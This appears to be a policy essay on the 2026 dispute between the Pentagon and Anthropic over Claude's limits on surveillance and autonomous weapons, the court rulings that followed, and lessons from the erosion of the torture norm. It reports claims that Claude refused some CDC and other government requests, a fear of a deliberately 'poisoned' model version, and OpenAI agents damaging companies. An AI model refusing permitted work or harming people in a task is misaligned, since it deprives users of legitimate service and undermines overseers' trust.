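In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop its bans on the military using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without meaningful human control. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a security risk and moved most of its classified AI work off Claude. Whether this weakened a norm depends on whether one existed outside Anthropic's own contracts.

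### From contract to ultimatum

The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin, and most of the facts in it are undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial policy, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always excluded the two uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon does not seem to have considered the limits dangerous at first, since it gave the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

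In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to make it available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

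By then, Dario Amodei was negotiating for Anthropic by email with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The emails became public in court at the end of June, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic*. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

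Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would not need a product that was too dangerous to use.

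Events then moved quickly:

- **26 February:** Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.
- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.
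- **28 February:** The war with Iran began.
- **2 March:** Michael wrote a four-page memo setting out the reasons for the designation.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws.
- **4 March:** Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- **9 March:** Anthropic challenged the designations in San Francisco and Washington.

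According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the government had never before used the label against an American company in this way.

The war made judges more cautious, but it cannot explain the Pentagon's demand, which was made months before the war began. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend one of the designations while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

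### The government's case

The government mainly argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

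This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict what the armed forces do, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives, who can change the company's limits whenever they like. People who approve of these two limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let the military use its software to defend a particular ally.

The Pentagon also feared interference with operations. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

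Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon added that cancelling its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed the risk, because the company could still reach Pentagon systems as a subcontractor.

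### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only that a company which knows how its product fails may decline to sell it for uses it considers unsafe.

He thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough to limit surveillance. Suppose an agency lawfully buys records of where millions of phones have been. Its analysts could follow only a few people by hand, but an AI system could reconstruct almost everyone's movements, friendships and habits. This would break no rule, because lawmakers never expected it to be possible. An "all lawful uses" standard would therefore permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

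The evidence in Lin's court also undercut the fear that Anthropic might interfere. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The CDC had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation his colleague had asked about. Michael claimed in mid-March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a mission, but the government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

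The telephone call is harder for Anthropic to defend, because a commander who urgently needed an exception would have had to wait for a company's answer. Anthropic could reply that it was being flexible, since a limit without exceptions would always mean no, but even a flexible limit leaves the decision to the supplier.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under one of the laws Hegseth used. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* points out that the different statutes partly explain why the courts' early rulings differed. The statutes also partly explain the difference between their final decisions, Lin's on 27 August and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September.

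| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Actions under review | The designation under a military procurement law, Trump's order, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier who may restrict how a system works, whatever the motive |
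| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it received prompt notice and could contest the decision |

Lin found that the government's stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and two days later he told Amodei that they were close to a deal. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead. The law also required officials to consider milder measures, and nothing in the record showed that they had. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump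 had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the decision depended heavily on the meaning of two verbs. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system's design to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive.

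On that reading, Anthropic's openness about its limits was no defence. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had blocked government users' requests more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

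Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she warned, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". A company that licensed mapping software for training exercises and blocked its use in combat might count as a risk, even if it disclosed the restriction prominently in the contract.

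Henderson's reading seems more natural. In a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, "otherwise manipulate" most likely means similar conduct. In the majority's favour, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which may mean that the others don't require malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats the law was meant to address.

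Neither ruling protects the two limits. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so Anthropic's victory in her court protects its right to criticize the government without retaliation, but not its terms of sale. The D.C. Circuit's decision also lets the department keep Claude out of its contractors' military work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

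### Where the work went

*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a military AI system run by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. The 90 percent figure is Michael's own and does not show how the work was divided among other suppliers.

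Google, OpenAI and xAI were already working with the military. In July 2025 they signed agreements like Anthropic's, each also worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes meant to "improve military advantage" and to exchange information with the Pentagon, so Anthropic was as closely involved in military work as the others.

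Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the terms of OpenAI's contract.

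Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. Many of the released pages are heavily redacted, and by September the only classified-network contract the government had released was OpenAI's. But Hegseth's January memo shows that the Pentagon wanted every company to accept "any lawful use." A company that accepts this without exceptions leaves the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance to the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

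Those rules don't ban autonomous weapons. The Defense Department issued the main one, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't define "appropriate", and the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

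### Erosion, a dispute over authority, or no norm at all?

The case for erosion rests on how the Pentagon's behavior changed. The department used Claude under both limits for about two years, then told its staff to abandon "utopian idealism", demanded that Anthropic drop the limits, and punished the company when it refused. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. If suppliers now stop asking for such limits, the Pentagon will have weakened an expectation that was just beginning to form.

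But officials did not openly argue for the forbidden uses. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and the military said that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the Iran war. Hegseth, Blanche and the D.C. Circuit's majority all spoke mainly about who gets to decide. Michael's "very close" email also suggests that the two sides were not far apart on wording. This evidence favours the view that they disagreed about who may set the limits but accepted, at least in public, that people should control the use of force.

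That reading does not explain why the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. If it had been concerned only with its authority, it could have changed suppliers, as Amodei had offered to help it do. The two sides also disagreed about what surveillance to allow, not only about who decides. Amodei wanted to rule out some things that the law allows, while the Pentagon insisted on keeping every lawful option.

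There may also have been little established norm to erode. The two limits had force only as terms in one company's contract, with no means of enforcement, and Hegseth said that no other supplier had asked for them. Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes, so a European company in the same position would also have only its contract to rely on. Employees of OpenAI and Google and retired senior military officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but they could have opposed its punishment without endorsing its limits. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm was still emerging and was not near a tipping point.

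The dispute probably affected the two limits differently. The Pentagon already had a rule about human judgment in the use of force, and officials say they still follow it, so the argument over weapons was largely about who may make that rule stricter. No comparable rule ever covered AI-assisted surveillance of Americans by lawful means, and Anthropic failed to establish one. The dispute most clearly eroded the more modest working assumption that a company could sell AI to the military and keep a few safety conditions in the contract.

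If authority were the Pentagon's only concern, it could adopt the same limits as its own policy or ask Congress to enact them. Michael has shown little interest in doing either. In September he said the department needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harm.

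## What does the torture case predict for AI safety norms, and where does the comparison fail?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic resembles the torture case in some ways, but resemblances are easy to find between any two security disputes. The comparison is useful only if it produces predictions that could prove wrong. The six predictions below are inferences from what happened in the United States after 2001. They apply when a government treats AI as an emergency, which the United States has so far done only in part.

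| Prediction | Evidence from the torture case | What would count against it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep endorsing a safety rule while narrowing what it covers | Strong. Government lawyers did this to the torture ban, and earlier officials did it to the ban on assassination. | Officials openly reject the rule, or leave its definition alone under heavy pressure. |
| Officials authorize exceptions in secret | Strong for interrogation, but it comes from one administration. | Governments publish exceptions and their legal basis when they make them. |
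| Absolute limits become factors to weigh | Strong. CIA lawyers were weighing torture against lives saved before the agency held its first prisoner. | Officials refuse to cross a limit although they expect a large benefit from crossing it. |
| Active partners change more than bystanders | Mixed. Repression grew among the CIA's autocratic partners, but their torture scores did not worsen. | Companies that do secret government work keep the same safety practices as those that don't. |
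| Professionals object first | Fairly strong. FBI agents and Navy investigators did, though CIA officers and Justice Department lawyers carried out the policy. | Engineers and testers stay silent while politicians or the public object. |
| A reversal stays fragile if nobody answers for the violation | Weak. Almost nobody faced punishment, yet the 2015 statute has held, though without a severe test. | A restored rule holds in a serious new emergency although nobody paid for breaking it. |

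### What has happened in AI so far

An official who narrows a definition can still claim to obey the rule, which is easier than attacking a rule most people support. The clearest AI example is "responsible AI", a phrase the Pentagon had used to mean checking a system throughout its working life. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, kept the phrase but used it to mean avoiding models with ideological "tuning" or with usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this change openly, whereas the Bush administration's lawyers redefined torture in secret.

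Under President Trump's June order on frontier models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) could make a change less visibly, by raising the classified threshold for "covered" models until few qualified while the public text stayed the same. Nothing so far suggests that this has happened.

When an exception is secret, officials don't have to defend it to people who might reject it. On 1 September a nonprofit sued for records about the government's AI testing framework, including which companies take part and its legal authority, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

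Leaked information about the secret practice doesn't fit the prediction well. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Yet testing is supposed to be voluntary under the June order. In 2002 the secret practice was laxer than the public rule, but here it seems to be stricter. VandeHei does not name the models or explain the decisions, so the administration may have used persuasion rather than a veto in some of these cases.

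Hegseth was plainly weighing risks when he wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is less alarming than weighing torture against lives, because few AI safety norms were ever absolute, and a sensible regulator does compare the risks of delay with the risks of release. But Hegseth told officials to accept his answer in advance instead of making that comparison for each system.

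Partners may change because they learn new methods, or because the stronger party rewards those who cooperate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Such terms might persuade companies to drop their limits, or they might only drive away the companies that want limits. Schmidt and Sikkink faced the same difficulty with the CIA's partners, since a government already planning a crackdown may have been more willing to help. A fair test would follow the same companies before and after they took on secret work,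 and check whether the safety rules for their civilian products changed too.

Professionals tend to object first because they know the rule and see the work up close. AI employees did speak early, in the July letter on pacing and, at OpenAI, in warnings about security before the breach. The government's testers are in a weaker position. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), their centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials who described the White House's growing role asked for anonymity to protect the people still working there.

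AI might also reduce the number of professionals whose cooperation a government needs. In *How Norms Die*, Kutz argues that drones let civilian leaders use lethal force without going through the broader military staff, some of whom might have resisted. If software replaces most of the analysts in a surveillance programme, a government may need only a few engineers to carry out an order that once required hundreds of people. Those engineers would also lack the long, shared training in the laws of war that military lawyers had.

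The United States has no restored AI safety rule, so no one can test how strong a restored rule would be. The testing rule in the June order would be easy to lose because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If a later official stopped the tests, neither a company nor a citizen could sue.

### How an emergency could weaken outside testing

The following scenario is an inference meant to show what to look for. It concerns the norm that outsiders test a powerful model before its developer releases it. In the scenario, a foreign group is using AI to break into American hospitals and power companies, and an American developer has a new model that could find and repair the flaws the attackers are exploiting. The White House wants the model in use tomorrow, but government testers want 30 days to test it first.

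**The excluded option enters the discussion.** Someone suggests sending the model to hospitals now and testing it later. The suggestion is reasonable, and a person can make it without opposing testing. The sign of this transition would be a contract, plan or emergency rule that allows untested release where earlier ones did not. The transition would mean less for AI than it did for torture, because American law has never required a federal test before release. But it would change the expectation that a company with a testing agreement will use it.

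**Testing becomes one cost among others.** Officials now compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a faulty model. Suppose each week of delay costs $1 billion on average, because it adds two percentage points to the chance of an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. A serious flaw that nobody catches would cost $20 billion. A four-week test finds any such flaw, while a one-week test finds three-quarters of them. These figures are illustrative assumptions, and they give the following expected costs:

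| Chance that the model has a serious flaw | No test | One-week test | Four-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | $4 billion |
| 30% | $6 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |

An official who believes the 5 percent figure will skip the test. That decision rests on a guess, however rigorous the calculation looks, because the test was supposed to reveal the chance of a flaw. If the true chance is 30 percent, skipping the test is the worst of the three choices. Compared with skipping, the one-week test costs slightly more if the chance is 5 percent but saves $3.5 billion if it is 30 percent.

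One sign of this transition would be officials setting the length of a test to limit delay, without asking how long the testers need. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft of the June order to 14, according to BGR, and the signed order allows 30. This bargaining is suggestive but does not by itself show erosion, because any rule of this kind has to settle on some number. It would be more worrying if nobody could say what testers can accomplish in 30 days that they cannot in 14.

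As the crisis continues, officials start to see the testing team as the reason hospitals are still offline. They might appoint someone to grant waivers, judge staff by how fast they approve models, or reassign testers who object, all of which would leave records.

The Pentagon has already taken some of these steps with its own systems, though the norm there is a related one, military testing before use rather than outside testing before release. Hegseth's January memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not found in statute, and tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". It also calls for measuring deployment speed and for putting the newest models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth said in a speech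 that the department was "blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

A defender of the board could say that military approvals often duplicate one another, and that removing a redundant form makes nobody less safe. That may be true of many waivers, and a published count that separated waived paperwork from waived tests would show how many.

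**People stop mentioning the rule.** Companies would announce new models without saying whether any outsider had tested them, and reporters would no longer ask. American practice is nowhere near this point, since six large developers promised in September to accept independent audits.

Like the CIA lawyers' draft of November 2001, the January memo contains the first three transitions at once. It raises the possibility of fielding systems with less testing, justifies this by the risk of moving slowly, and creates a body to remove obstacles. But the lawyers' draft was secret, while the memo is largely public, with a classified annex covering some special projects, so critics could respond to it within weeks.

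The scenario could also end with the norm intact. Officials might give testers one week, release the model only to hospitals, finish the full test afterwards and publish a summary of the results. Such an exception would show that people still felt bound by the rule when it was hard to follow.

### Should an AI safety rule be precise?

Circumstances in AI change within months. On Panke and Petersohn's theory, such rapid change puts a precise rule in danger of abolition, because its opponents cannot easily reinterpret it. For example, a law might require outsiders to run a named set of cyber tests from 2026. Within a year or two, every new model might pass them all, or fail them all. An official who wanted to end outside testing could then cite the useless tests as a reason to repeal the whole law.

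The torture case also shows the danger of a vague rule, because the definition of severe pain gave government lawyers room to approve waterboarding. Kutz denies that the ban was vague in any way that mattered, and thinks officials knowingly replaced a restrictive norm with a permissive one. If he is right, better drafting would not have saved the ban. But the classified opinion that the CIA relied on is mostly an argument about what "severe", "prolonged" and "intended" mean, so the vagueness at least helped people who had already decided what they wanted.

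Precise rules seem better for AI, mainly because people can see when one is broken or repealed, whereas a classified memo can narrow a vague one without anyone outside noticing. Panke and Petersohn's evidence is six illustrative case studies, which is enough to take the danger of repeal seriously but not to estimate how likely it is.

Lawmakers can also reduce that danger by separating the duty from its details. The 2015 interrogation statute, for example, requires agencies to follow the Army's manual but lets the government revise the manual. An AI statute could require an outside test of every covered model before release, and leave the choice of tests to a public manual that experts update several times a year.

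The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons takes the opposite approach. Its central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", can fit almost any technology. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The reviews should keep the directive current, but they will do little to stop the Pentagon from accepting less human judgment as "appropriate", because it both writes and interprets the directive.

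### Where the comparison fails

Kutz limits his argument to norms about a state's use of force and doesn't claim that other norms decline in the same way. Most AI safety norms are also young, and few have the force of law. The torture ban had to weaken a great deal before it stopped protecting prisoners, while outside testing could fail just because a few companies stopped doing it.

The Bush administration needed elaborate legal opinions because torture was a crime, whereas a company that skips a voluntary test needs none. Panke and Petersohn find that when a norm is not part of an international negotiating system, its challengers usually contest it by not complying. Narrow definitions and secret legal advice should therefore appear mainly where AI law is binding, for example in disputes over what counts as a reportable incident under California's or the European Union's rules. Elsewhere,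 companies are more likely to quietly ignore the norm, which is harder to detect because it produces fewer documents.

The two cases also differ in who gets hurt. Nearly all the CIA's prisoners were foreigners with no political influence in the United States. An unreliable AI system in a military network could kill American soldiers, and an uncontrolled one could damage American companies, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Khlaaf and Myers West write that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so lower military standards might spread to systems that ordinary people use. A government should therefore have selfish reasons to keep AI safe that it lacked in the case of torture.

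Self-interest may not be enough to protect AI safety norms. Torture also harmed the country that used it, most seriously when Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi's false claims became part of the case for invading Iraq. Officials did not foresee that harm, or gave it little weight beside the attack they feared. The harm from a badly tested model is similarly uncertain and may come later, while the disadvantages of delay are immediate. Self-interest probably protects AI norms best after a visible accident, while people still remember it.

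Rivalry makes the outlook for AI worse. Refusing to torture did not put a country at a lasting disadvantage to its enemies, but slowing AI development might, and companies and military planners will constantly warn leaders of this. The fear that followed the September 11 attacks also faded, and the CIA took few new prisoners after 2004, but competition with China has no comparable end. Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", which would make the wartime approach to testing more or less permanent.

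But treating AI as a security matter can also strengthen restraint, which is the best reason to doubt that safety norms will simply decline. According to VandeHei, at least three companies told the NSA and the government's testing centre in 2026 that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They added that the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

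In this episode, rivalry with China gave officials a reason to stop, because China might soon obtain anything an American laboratory discovered. Some security professionals made a similar argument about torture in 2002. The FBI's Pasquale D'Amuro warned that harsh methods would help al-Qaeda's propaganda. He lost the argument at the time, but the NSA has far more influence over AI than the FBI had over the CIA's prisons.

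The effect of security framing therefore probably depends on the norm. Officials have a motive to strengthen rules against capabilities that an enemy could steal or use, and they have done so with encryption and foreign access to Anthropic's models. They have less motive to protect public disclosure or limits on the government's own use of AI. In 2026 the testing centre stopped publishing its reports, and the Pentagon punished a company for insisting on two limits on military use. A government could well have strict, secret controls on dangerous models and few limits on its own surveillance.

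All these predictions also rest on a case that scholars studied because the norm gave way, and a case chosen for that reason cannot show how often norms survive the same pressure. Suppose governments face 100 emergencies, and in 40 of them officials start weighing a rule they had treated as absolute. If the rule collapses in four of those 40 and in none of the other 60, weighing will have preceded every collapse, but anyone who predicts a collapse whenever officials start weighing the rule will be wrong nine times out of ten.

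Spain and Britain suffered major bombings but did not build secret prisons. The FBI faced the same enemy as the CIA and kept its rules. A 2017 draft order to reconsider CIA interrogations was never adopted. These cases suggest that security pressure alone is not enough to erode a norm, and that institutions and law make a difference. However, the cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to give a probability that AI safety norms will erode.

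### Which safeguards does the evidence favour?

The limits on the Pentagon's waiver board are a good reason to put AI safety rules into statute. The board can waive requirements that the department or another agency created, but not those that Congress enacted. A testing rule in an executive order or a voluntary agreement lacks that protection.

Torture was already a federal crime in 2002, and that was not enough to prevent it. An AI statute would need to be as concrete as the 2015 law's list of interrogation methods, and specify who tests, when, and who records the result. The main drawback is delay. Congress might take months to correct a mistake, and in a real emergency a rigid rule could keep a useful defensive tool from hospitals. Writing a one-week emergency test into the law would solve much of this problem, because officials could then move quickly without claiming a power to ignore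 the law.

Outside enforcement matters because agencies that judge their own conduct tend to approve it. CIA contractors assessed the programme they had designed, and government lawyers relied on facts supplied by the CIA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the June order, which lets the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. The article proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive early access. According to the article, adding another assessor would take time and money, but these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

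The research centres would be more independent of the AI companies, whose money they do not take, than of the Pentagon, which already pays them under contract and would choose the assessors. They could catch an honest technical mistake, but they would be badly placed to resist a defence secretary who had decided that testing was a barrier. Sending their findings to Congress as well would help, because its members do not work for the secretary.

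Courts are more independent still, but they are slow. In April, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, partly because the country was at war. Judges may therefore be least willing to intervene when a safety rule is under the most pressure. Even so, fear of a later judgment restrained the CIA whenever its legal protection was in doubt. A right to sue could similarly discourage officials from waiving AI tests, although it might also make a cautious official refuse a necessary exception.

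Publication is easier than either. ABC News points out that American regulators crash-test cars and share the data. AI testers cannot always do the same, because full results from a hacking test could help an attacker. They could still publish the date of each test, who ran it and whether the model passed. Outsiders would then at least know when a company had released an untested model.

The torture record strongly supports protecting dissent, mainly as a way of creating evidence. Alberto Mora made the Pentagon suspend its methods by threatening to sign a memo, and the FBI agents' written complaints later helped investigators. The law could give AI testers the right to file an objection and send it to an inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress without a superior's permission. This would do little harm in an emergency if an objection did not stop the release. Giving every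 tester a veto would be riskier, because one mistaken person could hold up an urgent defence. Having more people handle classified objections would also make leaks more likely.

Of the safeguards, expiry dates get the least direct support from the torture case. An emergency exception with an expiry date should end automatically unless someone renews it. NSPM-11 similarly limits waivers of its rule on ending contracts to one year, and it requires agencies to report them to two White House advisers. Those waivers let a company keep its business and don't relax a safety requirement, but a waiver of a test could also have an expiry date.

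But renewal can easily become routine. The CIA suspended its techniques in 2004, and by May 2005 it had new legal opinions from the same office. An expiry date works better if someone outside the agency must approve the renewal and the public knows the date. For example, Protect Democracy (2026) noted in its court motion that the federal programme GOLD EAGLE depended on statutory protections that were due to expire on 30 September and that Congress was then debating. A deadline like that gives outsiders a good argument for seeing the records before the vote.

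An exception might lapse in the middle of an attack because Congress is deadlocked or in recess. A single automatic extension of two or three weeks would cover most such cases. A longer one would again let officials wait for the extension and never explain why they still needed the exception.
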